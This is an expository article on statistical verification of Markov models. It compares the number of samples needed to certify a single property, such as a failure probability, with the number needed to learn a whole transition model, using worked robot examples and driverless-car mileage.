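# Certifying one property of a Markov system versus learning its whole transition model

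## Markov models, properties and ways of collecting data

A Markov model describes a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action a controller takes. Formal verification uses such models to check whether a system meets its specification, and reinforcement learning uses them to look for good controllers from experience. In both fields, the transition probabilities are often unknown, so people have to work from data.

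Someone who wants to show that such a system is safe can use the data in two ways. They can directly estimate one number, such as the probability that the system fails under a given controller. Or they can learn the transition model, the full table of transition probabilities, and compute the failure probability from it. The table can also be used to answer many other questions, but with S states and A actions it has about S²A entries, and the amount of data needed to estimate them all accurately grows accordingly. The number of samples needed to estimate a single failure probability directly does not depend on S. Finding the best value over all controllers takes an intermediate number of samples, on the order of SA.

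### Chains, decision processes and policies

A Markov chain has a finite set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next one. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller in state s chooses an action a, and the system moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) notes that verification researchers also call a policy a "scheduler" or "strategy". Fixing a policy removes the choices and turns the MDP into a Markov chain. Policies can also randomise or depend on the past, but for the two kinds of question below, there is always a best policy that assigns one fixed action to each state.

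*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) illustrates MDPs with a robot on a 3×2 grid that has a goal and a hazard. A simpler example is enough here. A robot starts in a corridor, eventually reaches either its dock or the bottom of a stairwell, and then stays there permanently. In the corridor, the controller has two actions. "Fast" takes the robot to the dock with probability 0.9 and into the stairwell with probability 0.1. "Slow" takes it to the dock with probability 0.19, into the stairwell with probability 0.01, and leaves it in the corridor with probability 0.80, in which case the controller chooses again.

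A property is a question about the system's runs that has a numerical answer. One example is the probability of ever reaching the stairwell, which is called a reachability probability. It is 0.1 under the fast policy. Let x be its value under the slow policy. The robot can reach the stairwell either by falling at once or by staying put and facing the same risk again, so x = 0.01 + 0.80x, which gives x = 0.05. Similarly, in any finite Markov chain, the reachability probability is 1 in target states and 0 in states with no path to a target. In every other state, it is the average of the successors' reachability probabilities, weighted by the transition probabilities.

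Reinforcement learning usually works with rewards instead. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from there on, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t for some discount factor γ below 1. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where a is the policy's action in s and the sum runs over all next states s′. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it spends at the dock and nothing elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Being at the dock is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From the corridor, the fast policy is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1 and the slow one about 6.1. So the slow policy halves the risk of a fall and the fast policy earns more, and which of them is "best" depends on the property. A reachability probability is itself a value, without discounting: pay 1 on first reaching the target, and the expected payment equals the probability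 of getting there.

### Guarantees and thresholds

An estimate that comes from random data can always be badly off through bad luck. The usual standard is therefore "probably approximately correct". An estimate v̂ of the true number v meets it with error ε and failure chance δ if

Pr(|v̂ − v| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The value v is fixed, and only the data are random. Certifying a property means giving an estimate of this kind, or a one-sided bound with the same confidence. An upper bound on the failure probability is enough for a safety claim. The inequality must hold for every possible true value of v. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* because several textbook confidence intervals reach their stated confidence only on average over the possible values, and fall short for some of them.

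The guarantee also depends on the rule for when to stop collecting data. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use a four-state example to show that repeatedly computing an interval and collecting more data until it is narrow enough can fail. Each interval is valid for a sample size chosen beforehand, but someone who decides when to stop by watching the data has many chances to stop when the data are misleading. In the worst case, this happens at some point with probability one. They found this mistake in most earlier methods for MDPs. It can be avoided by fixing the sample size in advance or by using intervals designed to hold for all sample sizes at once.

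One task is to estimate a number, such as the maximum probability of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. A different task is to test whether a probability meets a threshold, such as whether the robot reaches the goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8 under every strategy. In *Statistical Model Checking*, Legay and Delahaye (2010) treat the second task as a hypothesis test of p ≥ θ against p < θ, with a separate limit on the chance of each wrong verdict. No fixed number of runs is enough to reliably distinguish a p just above θ from one just below it, so the tester sets an indifference region around θ, within which either verdict is acceptable.

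Budde and colleagues connect the two tasks. The half-width of the indifference region corresponds to ε, and any valid confidence interval can serve as a test with the answers yes, no and unknown. If the robot's owner tolerates a fall probability of at most 0.08, an estimate of 0.05 ± 0.02 shows that the robot meets the limit, while 0.05 ± 0.04 gives the answer unknown. A test that examines runs one at a time can stop early when p is far from θ, so answering a threshold question often takes fewer runs than making a precise estimate. However, the test doesn't estimate p, so its result is little help if the threshold changes later.

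### Three kinds of access to data

How much one can learn from a given number of samples depends on how one can collect them. The least restrictive way is to use a generative model, a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state. (The term is unrelated to generative AI.) *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes each returned state as an independent draw from P(· | s, a). Because one can sample from a rare state without first steering the system into it, this is the standard setting for finding the minimum amount of data needed to answer a question.

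Often the experimenter can only restart the system in its initial state and choose actions as it runs, so they observe a state only when a run reaches it. If one run in a million visits some state, a single observation from it takes about a million runs. This is a serious problem for learning a transition table that is accurate in every row, but it matters little for estimating the failure probability under one policy, because states that the policy rarely visits contribute little to that probability.

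The most restrictive case is a fixed log of past transitions with no chance to collect more. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, name two difficulties with such data: limited coverage, and a mismatch between the logged behaviour and the policy of interest. If the robot's log contains only slow trips, then the log, however long, holds no evidence about the fast action.

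*The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an intermediate arrangement, the local simulator, which can restart from any state that an earlier run has visited but from no other. Small differences in access can greatly affect how much data is needed. In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) studies how to find a nearly best policy within a given class. When a generative model or a local simulator is available, one measure of the class's complexity determines the worst-case amount of data. When the learner can only run the system from the start, a small value of this measure does not guarantee that a small amount of data will suffice.

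Sample counts are in different units under different kinds of access. A query to a generative model yields one transition, while a run yields one per step. One therefore has to multiply the number of runs by their length before comparing it with a number of queries.

Kueffner and colleagues explicitly distinguish access to a system from prior knowledge of it. They call a system white-box if its transition probabilities are known, grey-box if only the possible transitions are known, and black-box if neither is known. Questions without a time limit are difficult for black-box systems. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that this ever happens is 1 if heads is possible and 0 if it is not, and no finite sequence of tails can show which is true. A guarantee then needs an extra assumption, such as a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Discounting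 or a fixed number of steps removes this difficulty, because very late events then have little or no effect. In the older literature, Legay and Delahaye use the terms differently. Their white-box system can produce as many runs as one likes, while their black-box system is a fixed set of runs.

### One answer or the whole table

In verification, statistical model checking (SMC) means answering questions about a system from simulated runs, with a stated confidence. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) distinguishes two SMC problems. Property-SMC means finding an interval that contains the value of one objective with probability at least 1 − δ. Model-SMC means finding an interval for every transition probability, so that all the intervals are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ. In the paper's example of a die with unknown bias, estimating the chance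 of an even number is Property-SMC, and estimating the chances of all six faces is Model-SMC.

Solving one of these problems does not solve the other with the same accuracy, and Meggendorfer and colleagues give a reason for each direction.

Even if every estimated transition probability is within ε of the true one, the value computed from them can be off by more than ε. Suppose someone estimates the slow action's probabilities as 0.02 for the stairwell, 0.18 for the dock and 0.80 for staying. Each estimate is within 0.01 of the true probability, but the computed fall probability is 0.02/0.20 = 0.10 instead of 0.05. The robot makes five attempts on average before it leaves the corridor, and the error affects each attempt. The error is larger if the robot stays in place more often. If the true probabilities are 0.001, 0.019 and 0.98, the fall probability is still 0.05, but estimates of 0.011,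 0.009 and 0.98 give 0.55.

Conversely, an accurate value does not require an accurate table, because some transitions do not affect the value. The fast action does not affect the risk of the slow policy. The slow action's three probabilities do not need separate estimates either, because the fall probability depends only on the ratio of 0.01 to 0.19. Counting how finished trips end is enough to estimate that ratio, without recording how long the trips took. Meggendorfer and colleagues identify further cases for the maximum probability of reaching a target. If one action leads to the target with certainty, the other actions in that state do not matter. In another case, a controller can keep the system within a group of states indefinitely and move it from any state in the group to any other with probability 1. All states in the group then have the same value, so only the transitions that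 leave the group need estimating.

Their definition of Property-SMC defines the value as the maximum over all policies. It therefore covers two tasks with very different data needs, evaluating one given controller (an MDP with a single action in each state) and finding the best value that any controller can achieve. Direct simulation handles only the first. Legay and Delahaye warn that simulation cannot handle a system that still has open choices, because the runs then come from no single distribution. For the second task, most SMC methods have in effect solved Model-SMC first and then computed bounds on the value from the resulting intervals. This approach needs more memory as well as more data. According to Budde and colleagues, simulation uses a constant amount of memory, while a learned model uses an amount quadratic in the number of states.

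People also sample Markov chains and MDPs for different reasons. Kueffner and colleagues observe that people who simulate a Markov chain usually know the model already but find it too large to solve, so they care about computing time. People who sample an MDP typically do not know its probabilities and find each observation hard to obtain, so they care about the number of samples.

### Two scales of accuracy

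An estimate with an error of 0.5 is useless for a probability but can be quite good for a value, because values can have a wider range. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, a discounted value lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), the sum of 1 + γ + γ² + …. Chen and colleagues call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon because it is proportional to the number of steps after which a reward has lost half its weight. For γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10, and a reward loses half its weight in between six and seven steps.

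In published sample sizes for values, ε is in these larger units. These sample sizes can be compared with those for probabilities by expressing the error as a share of the range, ε̄ = (1 − γ)ε. A sample size proportional to 1/((1 − γ)^k ε²) is then proportional to 1/((1 − γ)^(k−2) ε̄²), which has two fewer powers of the horizon. At γ = 0.9, a relative error of ε̄ = 0.05 corresponds to ε = 0.5, so using 0.05 for ε makes the sample size 100 times too large.

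In a large system, estimating each transition probability to within 0.05 is a very weak standard. If a row of the transition matrix has a million entries, they average one millionth each. A row of zeros would meet the standard whenever no next state has a probability above 0.05. A more meaningful measure is the sum of the absolute errors across the row. Half of that sum, the total variation distance, is the largest error in the estimated probability of any set of next states.

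The following system serves as a running example, with one set of numbers for every method.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| States, S | 1,000,000 |
| Actions, A | 10 |
| Discount factor, γ | 0.9 (effective horizon 10) |
| Range of values | 0 to 10 |
| Target error | 5% of the range: 0.5 for a value, 0.05 for a probability |
| Failure chance, δ | 0.05 |
| State-action pairs, SA | 10^7 |
| Transition probabilities, S²A | about 10^13 |

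The example has no helpful structure because any state may follow any other. Its transition model would take up 80 terabytes at eight bytes per entry. Querying every state-action pair once takes ten million samples and reveals only one of a million possible successors for each pair.

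## Estimating one probability by simulating runs

Estimating a failure probability under a fixed policy only requires running the system many times and counting the failures. For the robot with the slow policy, the tester records a 1 for a fall and a 0 for a safe arrival, puts the robot back in the corridor and starts again. After n independent runs, the share of ones, p̂, estimates the fall probability p. In statistical model checking, the runs are usually computer simulations, and a program checks each one against the property.

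### How many runs are enough

Each run is like the toss of a biased coin that shows 1 with probability p. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the outcomes. For any λ > 0, the estimate is too high by ε or more exactly when exp(λ Σ(Xᵢ − p)) is at least exp(λnε). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative random quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. Because the runs are independent, the mean of the exponential is a product of n factors, one per run. Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by exp(λ²/8) for any outcome that lies between 0 and 1. Together these give

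Pr(p̂ − p ≥ ε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, so the chance of an error of ε or more in either direction is at most 2 exp(−2nε²). This is at most δ if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This is Hoeffding's inequality. Verification papers often call it the Okamoto bound, after a 1959 result for coin tosses, or the Chernoff bound. With δ = 0.05, it gives 738 runs for ε = 0.05 and 18,445 runs for ε = 0.01. Increasing precision requires many more runs than increasing confidence. Halving ε quadruples the number of runs, while reducing δ a hundredfold, from 0.05 to 0.0005, only raises it from 738 to 1,659 at ε = 0.05.

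This derivation assumes only that the outcomes are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the same mean p, so n does not depend on the number of states. The transition probabilities determine p and affect how long a run takes, but they do not affect n. The robot and the running example with a million states therefore both need 738 runs. If each run in the large system lasts 100 steps, the tester sees 73,800 transitions, and more than 99% of the ten million state-action pairs never occur in the data. Legay and Delahaye point out that the system does not have to be Markov unless the property itself contains a further question about probabilities.

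The same argument works for values, except that if outcomes lie between a and b, the number of runs is multiplied by (b − a)². In the running example, the target error for a value is also 5% of the range, so 738 runs are again enough, apart from a small allowance for cutting off each discounted run after finitely many steps.

### What a run has to provide

The coin-toss argument requires a fixed policy, but some systems leave choices open that nobody thinks of as a policy. Ngo and Legay (2016), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking*, studied simulations of electronic hardware in which several processes can be ready to run at once. They wrote a scheduler that picks one of them uniformly at random. This fixes the policy and makes the method valid, but the estimate is an average over orderings, so a rare ordering that always causes a failure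 barely changes it. Finding the worst ordering involves many policies at once and takes more data.

The tester must also be able to restart the system so that one run does not influence the next. Consecutive stretches of a single long run generally do not meet this condition, because each stretch starts in the state where the previous one ended.

Each run must show in finite time whether the property holds. For a property such as "no fall within 100 steps", 100 steps are always enough. For this reason, Ngo and Legay use a logic in which every "eventually" and "always" has a time limit. Without a limit, a run that has not failed yet may still fail later, and the simulation can stop it only after recognising that it can never leave its current group of states. Budde and colleagues note that recognising such groups can require storing every state visited, so simulation loses the advantage of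 constant memory use. Their software relies on the groups being single states, like the dock and the stairwell, as they are in most benchmark models. A later section returns to properties without a time limit.

Finally, the simulator has to match the real system. If the robot falls with probability 0.05 in reality and 0.03 in the simulator, more runs only produce a more precise estimate of 0.03. Engineers who fit a simulator to data have to include that data in the total, so they also need to know how much data a sufficiently accurate model takes.

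### Getting by with fewer runs

Hoeffding's bound requires nearly twice as many runs as necessary even at p = ½, where p̂ varies most. The interval that Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934 uses exact binomial probabilities instead, and it has the stated confidence for every n and every p. Its upper end is the value of p at which seeing the observed number of failures or fewer would have probability δ/2, and its lower end is the value at which seeing that number or more would have probability δ/2. For ε = 0.01, Budde and colleagues give a worst case of 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for Hoeffding's bound, and they recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval as the default method. The usual normal approximation, which has no guarantee, gives 9,604, so few more runs could be saved at p = ½.

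The saving is larger when p is near 0 or 1. Suppose the robot falls in 37 of 738 runs. Hoeffding's interval extends from 0 to 0.10, and the Clopper–Pearson interval from about 0.035 to 0.07. Only the second interval shows that the robot meets its owner's limit of 0.08.

To benefit from a small p when ε is fixed in advance, one needs some evidence that p is small. A two-step method obtains it from a pilot experiment and uses part of δ to do so. Say that 1,000 pilot runs contain 50 falls. With 99% confidence, p is then at most 0.07. Massart's bound is a refinement of Hoeffding's that takes p into account, and for p below ½ it requires

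n ≥ 2 (p + ε/3)(1 − p − ε/3) ln(2/δ) / ε².

With p = 0.07, ε = 0.01 and the remaining δ = 0.04, this comes to 5,317 runs. Including the pilot runs, the total is about 6,300, a third of Hoeffding's number. At p = ½ the formula is practically the same as Hoeffding's, so the pilot runs would have saved nothing.

Håkan Younes and Reid Simmons, who wrote one of the founding papers of statistical model checking, used Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test to answer threshold questions with fewer runs. For the robot's limit, the indifference region might run from 0.06 to 0.10. After every run, the tester divides the probability of the outcomes so far if p were 0.10 by their probability if p were 0.06. Each fall multiplies this ratio by 0.10/0.06 ≈ 1.67, and each safe arrival multiplies it by 0.90/0.94 ≈ 0.957. If each kind of wrong verdict is allowed a 5% chance, the tester declares the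 robot unsafe when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05 = 19 and safe when it drops to 1/19.

If the robot never falls, the sequential test takes 68 runs. At the true fall probability of 0.05, it takes about 185 runs on average, and in the middle of the indifference region about 400. A fixed-size test needs nearly 500 whatever the fall probability. However, the sequential test has no maximum number of runs, although it ends with probability 1.

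Wald's thresholds are approximations, but the actual chances of the two errors never add up to more than the planned total. In an example that Legay and Delahaye take from Younes, the planned error chances were 0.2 and 0.1, and 10,000 simulated repetitions gave error rates of 0.175 and 0.082.

A tester who wants an estimate can check the interval repeatedly and stop early without losing the guarantee by dividing δ among the checks. Kueffner and colleagues show that the interval's width depends on how δ is divided. After n runs, the width is proportional to √(ln(1/δᵢ)/n), where δᵢ is the share of δ given to check i. If the tester checks every 100 runs and halves the share each time, both ln(1/δᵢ) and n grow in proportion to i, so the width never shrinks to zero, however long the experiment lasts. Making the shares fall like 1/i² and doubling n between checks avoids this, and adds only a term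 of order log log n to the numerator under the root.

Kueffner and colleagues also construct a sequential counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson interval that is valid after every run. For each candidate value q, the method compares the probability of the data under q with their probability under forecasts that predict each run from only the earlier ones. It discards q once the second probability reaches 1/δ times the first. The chance that it ever discards the true p is at most δ.

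### Intervals that miss too often

Many tools use none of these methods. The textbook Wald interval is p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. If no run fails, p̂ is 0 and the interval has zero width, as though failure were impossible. With p = 0.05 and 50 runs, this happens about 8% of the time.

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. When the user fixes the number of runs, eight tools give an interval for a probability, and five of them use a method with a guarantee. When the user fixes the precision, only two of ten tools use a method with a guarantee, and both use the inefficient Okamoto bound. UPPAAL SMC uses the Clopper–Pearson interval correctly for a fixed number of runs, but it loses the guarantee when the user fixes the precision because it recomputes the interval after each run. PRISM uses Student's t intervals,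 which are only approximately valid for these data. The survey dates from late 2024, so some defaults may have changed.

The paper tested whether this matters on realistic models by repeating 5,000 experiments of 1,000 runs on each of 44 benchmark problems and counting how often a 95% interval contained the right answer. These problems involved expected rewards, so the results do not carry over directly to probabilities. The normal interval fell short of 95% by a statistically significant margin on 10 of the 44 problems, and on the worst one it contained the right answer 90.8% of the time. The version that adds runs until the interval is narrow enough fell short on 16, with a worst case of 72.3%. The average shortfall was small, since the normal interval was right 94.6% of the time and the other version 93.7%, but users cannot tell from the output whether their own model is one of the bad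 cases.

One small artificial chain gives a large reward about once in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the 95% normal interval contained the true mean only 39% of the time. It misses so often because in about 61% of experiments none of the 500 runs collects the reward, and the data then look as if there were no uncertainty.

Estimating an expected reward with guaranteed confidence requires a known upper limit on what one run can earn, because an outcome too rare to show up in the data could otherwise dominate the mean. For a total over c steps, a safe limit is c + 1 times the largest reward of any state. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, but when the number of runs is fixed, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the error in the whole distribution of rewards at once. With 738 runs and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the true share of runs that earn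 at most x is within 0.05 of the observed share, for every x. Moving the largest 5% of the observed rewards down to the minimum possible value gives a lower bound on the mean, and moving the smallest 5% up to the maximum gives an upper bound.

If all 738 runs score exactly 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, the new interval is 3.8 to 4.3, while Hoeffding's is 3.5 to 4.5. The new interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and is at least half as wide. On the 44 benchmark problems, Hoeffding's intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide as the new ones.

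If a run collects rewards until it reaches a goal, with no time limit, its total reward usually has no upper limit. Budde and colleagues prove that a two-sided guarantee on the mean is still possible in principle, but for one five-state chain their construction has to allow for runs of over 500 million steps. In practice they offer only a lower bound, which approaches the true mean as the number of runs grows. In their tests, ten times as many runs reduced the remaining gap by a factor of 2.6 on average. A lower bound is useful when the reward is income, but a safety claim about damage needs an upper bound, which their practical method doesn't provide.

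### Rare failures

An error of 0.01 is too large when the acceptable failure probability is one in a million. Testers then often hope to see no failures at all. If the failure probability is p or more, n independent runs all succeed with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at most 5% once n is at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p), or about 3/p. So 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 0.001, and three million show that it is below about one in a million. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures.

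A single failure is enough to fail such a test, and the tester cannot validly ignore it and continue. A tester can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but then needs about 4.7/p runs, or about 6.3/p to allow two.

Measuring a small probability takes far more runs than bounding it. The standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a relative error of r at 95% confidence requires roughly 3.84/(p r²) runs. For r = 0.2, that is enough runs to see about 96 failures, or 96 million runs at p = 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's formula with ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷ gives 46 trillion, because it doesn't account for how little p̂ varies when p is small. The number of runs still doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows in proportion to 1/p.

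Two techniques reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare failure. Suppose a system fails only if three safeguards break one after another, each with probability 0.01, so that p = 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling simulates a changed system in which each safeguard breaks with probability 0.5, so one run in eight fails. To correct for this, each failing run counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 1, which keeps the average at p. Every run's value then lies between 0 and 8 × 10⁻⁶, and by Hoeffding's inequality for that range, 2,951 runs are enough for a relative error of 20%.

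The correction requires knowing how much each step's probability has changed, which is possible in a simulator with editable code but not on a physical system with unknown probabilities. A bad choice of changes can also make some kinds of failure even rarer and give them very large weights. Most experiments then miss these failures and produce an estimate that is too low, with a misleadingly narrow interval. Budde and colleagues leave sound intervals for rare-event methods to future work.

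Splitting does not change the probabilities. It saves the state of a run each time another safeguard breaks and starts many new runs from there. The tester estimates the three probabilities of 0.01 separately and multiplies them. For a relative error of about 20%, this takes about 86,000 partial runs instead of 96 million complete ones. Splitting needs a simulator that can return to saved states, and someone has to find intermediate stages that lead towards failure. If the system can fail in a single improbable jump, there are no such stages and splitting does not help.

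### Test miles for driverless cars

A well-known application of the zero-failure rule treats each mile of driving as one run. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used it to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower, driverless cars would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death (ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for reported injuries and crashes, and for two more demanding goals.

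| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To show the rate is no higher, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To show the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

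The 275 million miles is a minimum, and even a good fleet would probably have a death before reaching it. Cars 20% safer than human drivers would cover that distance without a death only about 9% of the time.

Driverless cars have since driven almost exactly this far. The taxi company Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, which is plenty for estimating the rates of common outcomes. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected at its benchmark rate for human drivers. There is less data for single cities. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in such crashes over 8.6 million miles, but only about 1.9 would be expected over that distance at the benchmark rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time.

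The available data are still not enough to establish that Waymo's death rate is below the human rate. The company's safety page does not list deaths as a separate outcome. Even 271.3 million miles without a death would only put an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles on the rate, just above the human rate that RAND used. The comparison would also be unfair, because the RAND figure covers all roads and vehicles, while Waymo's cars, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand.

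A deeper problem with adding up miles over several years is that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Jones (2025) quotes this point from Lorenzo Strigini in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. Each new software version is a different policy with its own failure probability. Engineers also change the software in response to crashes, so the results of later miles depend on those of earlier ones, and the runs are no longer independent tosses of one coin. The total mileage is then evidence about a mixture of past versions, and the current version may be better or worse than that mixture.

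The argument is valid again if the developer counts only the current version's miles, but the bound is looser. If that version had driven 10 million miles without a death, the 95% upper bound would be 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. To count the older miles as well, the developer needs evidence that the update did not make the car more dangerous, and that evidence cannot come from a count of failure-free miles.

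## The cost of a transition model that is accurate everywhere

Failure-free miles are evidence about only one version of a controller. The entries of a transition table stay the same when engineers change the controller, so someone who knows the whole table can compute the failure probability of any version without running the system again. The amount of data needed to learn the table depends on how accurate each row has to be and how many samples that accuracy requires.

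### Learning one row

A row P(· | s, a) is a probability distribution over S next states. With a generative model, the learner queries the pair (s, a) n times and uses the observed frequencies as estimates. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute errors across the row.

The frequency of a next state with probability p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n), and its average absolute error is at most that. The sum of these standard deviations over the row is largest when all next states are equally likely, so

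average L1 error ≤ √((S − 1)/n).

Reaching an error of η therefore takes on the order of S/η² samples. The bound is close to exact. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014) report in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss* that for large n the worst-case average error approaches √(2(S − 1)/(πn)), about 20% below the bound. They also report that no other estimator does better.

Adding a confidence level costs little. Changing one of the n samples changes the L1 error by at most 2/n, so the error rarely exceeds its average by much. It is at most η with probability at least 1 − δ once

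n ≥ (√(S − 1) + √(2 ln(1/δ)))² / η².

To cover all ten million rows of the running example at once, the learner divides δ = 0.05 by ten million. The second square root is then 6.2, compared with 1,000 for the first, so n increases by about 1%.

No method avoids the factor S in the number of samples. Suppose someone groups the million next states into 500,000 pairs and tosses a coin for each pair to decide which member gets probability (1 + η)/S and which gets (1 − η)/S. The learner has to find 500,000 small biases, and finding some doesn't help with the others. Detecting a bias of size η takes about 1/η² observations of the pair, and on average only two of every S samples land in a given pair. The learner therefore needs about S/(2η²) samples to get most of the biases right. With far fewer, nearly half of the guesses are wrong, and the L1 error is close to η.

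The factor S comes from adding up the errors. Waggoner's *ℓp Testing and Learning of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that on the order of 1/η² samples are enough for any S if only the largest single error in the row matters. But a value is a weighted sum over all next states, so small errors in many entries can add up to a large error in the value.

When the system has no structure relating its SA rows, each row must be estimated from its own samples, so learning the whole table takes on the order of S²A/η² samples.

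### From accurate rows to accurate values

The simulation lemma gives the η that a value guarantee requires. Let V be the true value of a policy, V̂ the value computed from the estimated table, and Δ the largest difference between them in any state. Suppose every row has an L1 error of at most η and the rewards are known. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)].

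The first sum is the error from a single step. Both rows add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). After subtracting the midpoint of that range, none is larger in size than 1/(2(1 − γ)), and the sum is at most η/(2(1 − γ)). The second sum is an average of the errors in later states, so it is at most Δ. Hence Δ ≤ γη/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ, and therefore

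Δ ≤ γη / (2(1 − γ)²).

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the range of values and the other from repeating the error at every step. The bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a model with accurate transitions gave a wrong reachability probability.

For γ = 0.9 the bound is 45η. A value error of 0.5, or 5% of the range, requires η of about 0.011. Each row then takes about 8 × 10⁹ samples and the whole table about 8 × 10¹⁶, with constants and logarithms dropped. At a billion transitions per second, a simulator would need two and a half years. Estimating the value of one policy to the same accuracy took 738 runs, or about 74,000 transitions at 100 steps per run.

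### Which steps are loose

The lemma itself can hardly be improved for small errors. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges for a new error at every step, even for probability that has already gone astray. They track the overlap between the true and the predicted distribution over states instead. At least a share 1 − η/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to

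Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − η/2)).

The difference between the old and new bounds matters for large errors. At η = 0.22 and γ = 0.9, the old bound is 10, which is the entire range of values, and the new one is 5. In the running example, the new bound raises the permitted η only from 0.0111 to 0.0117, which saves about 10% of the samples.

Lobel and Parr also give an example that attains their bound exactly. The true system stays forever in a state with reward 1 per step, while the estimated model moves from that state to one with no reward with probability η/2 per step. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that a better result requires changing what the model is trained to get right, because a sharper analysis of the same quantity could improve the result only slightly.

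Most systems are much less extreme than this example. If the estimates for the robot's slow policy are 0.02, 0.18 and 0.80 instead of 0.01, 0.19 and 0.80, the L1 error is 0.02, and the lemma bounds the change in value by 0.9. The value actually falls from 6.1 to 5.8.

Several worst-case steps make the sample count larger than a typical question needs:

- The bound on the first sum is reached only if every overestimated next state has the lowest possible value and every underestimated one the highest, or the reverse. Sampling errors have no such pattern and largely cancel for any one value function, which is why planning needs far less data.
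- The derivation lets next-state values span the full range from 0 to 10. If they only ever span 2, the bound is 9η instead of 45η, and 25 times fewer samples are enough.
- Every row has to meet the same standard, including rows that the policy never uses.
- The count S/η² is for a row with S equally likely next states.

### Systems that are cheaper to learn

Real systems often have few possible successors per state. A robot, for example, can move only to neighbouring positions, however large the building is. If every state-action pair has at most Γ successors, each row takes on the order of Γ/η² samples instead of S/η², and the whole table takes on the order of SAΓ/η².

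A row can also need fewer samples because its probabilities are uneven. *κ-Explorer* (Gu, Mitra and Javidi, 2026) bounds the average L1 error of a row by c/√n, where c is the sum of √(P(1 − P)) over the next states. This sum is √(S − 1) for a uniform row and 0 for a deterministic one. The following table applies the bound, with the confidence term included, to the running example, assuming that all ten million rows are of the same type.

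| Each row of the table | c | Samples per row | Total | Time at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million equally likely next states | 1,000 | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.6 years |
| One next state with probability 0.99, the rest spread evenly over a million | 100 | 9.2 × 10⁷ | 9.2 × 10¹⁴ | 11 days |
| Ten equally likely next states | 3 | 6.8 × 10⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹² | 2 hours |

In the last case, the confidence term accounts for most of the samples, whereas it was negligible for the uniform rows. Each row here is so easy to learn that the main difficulty is being right about ten million of them at once.

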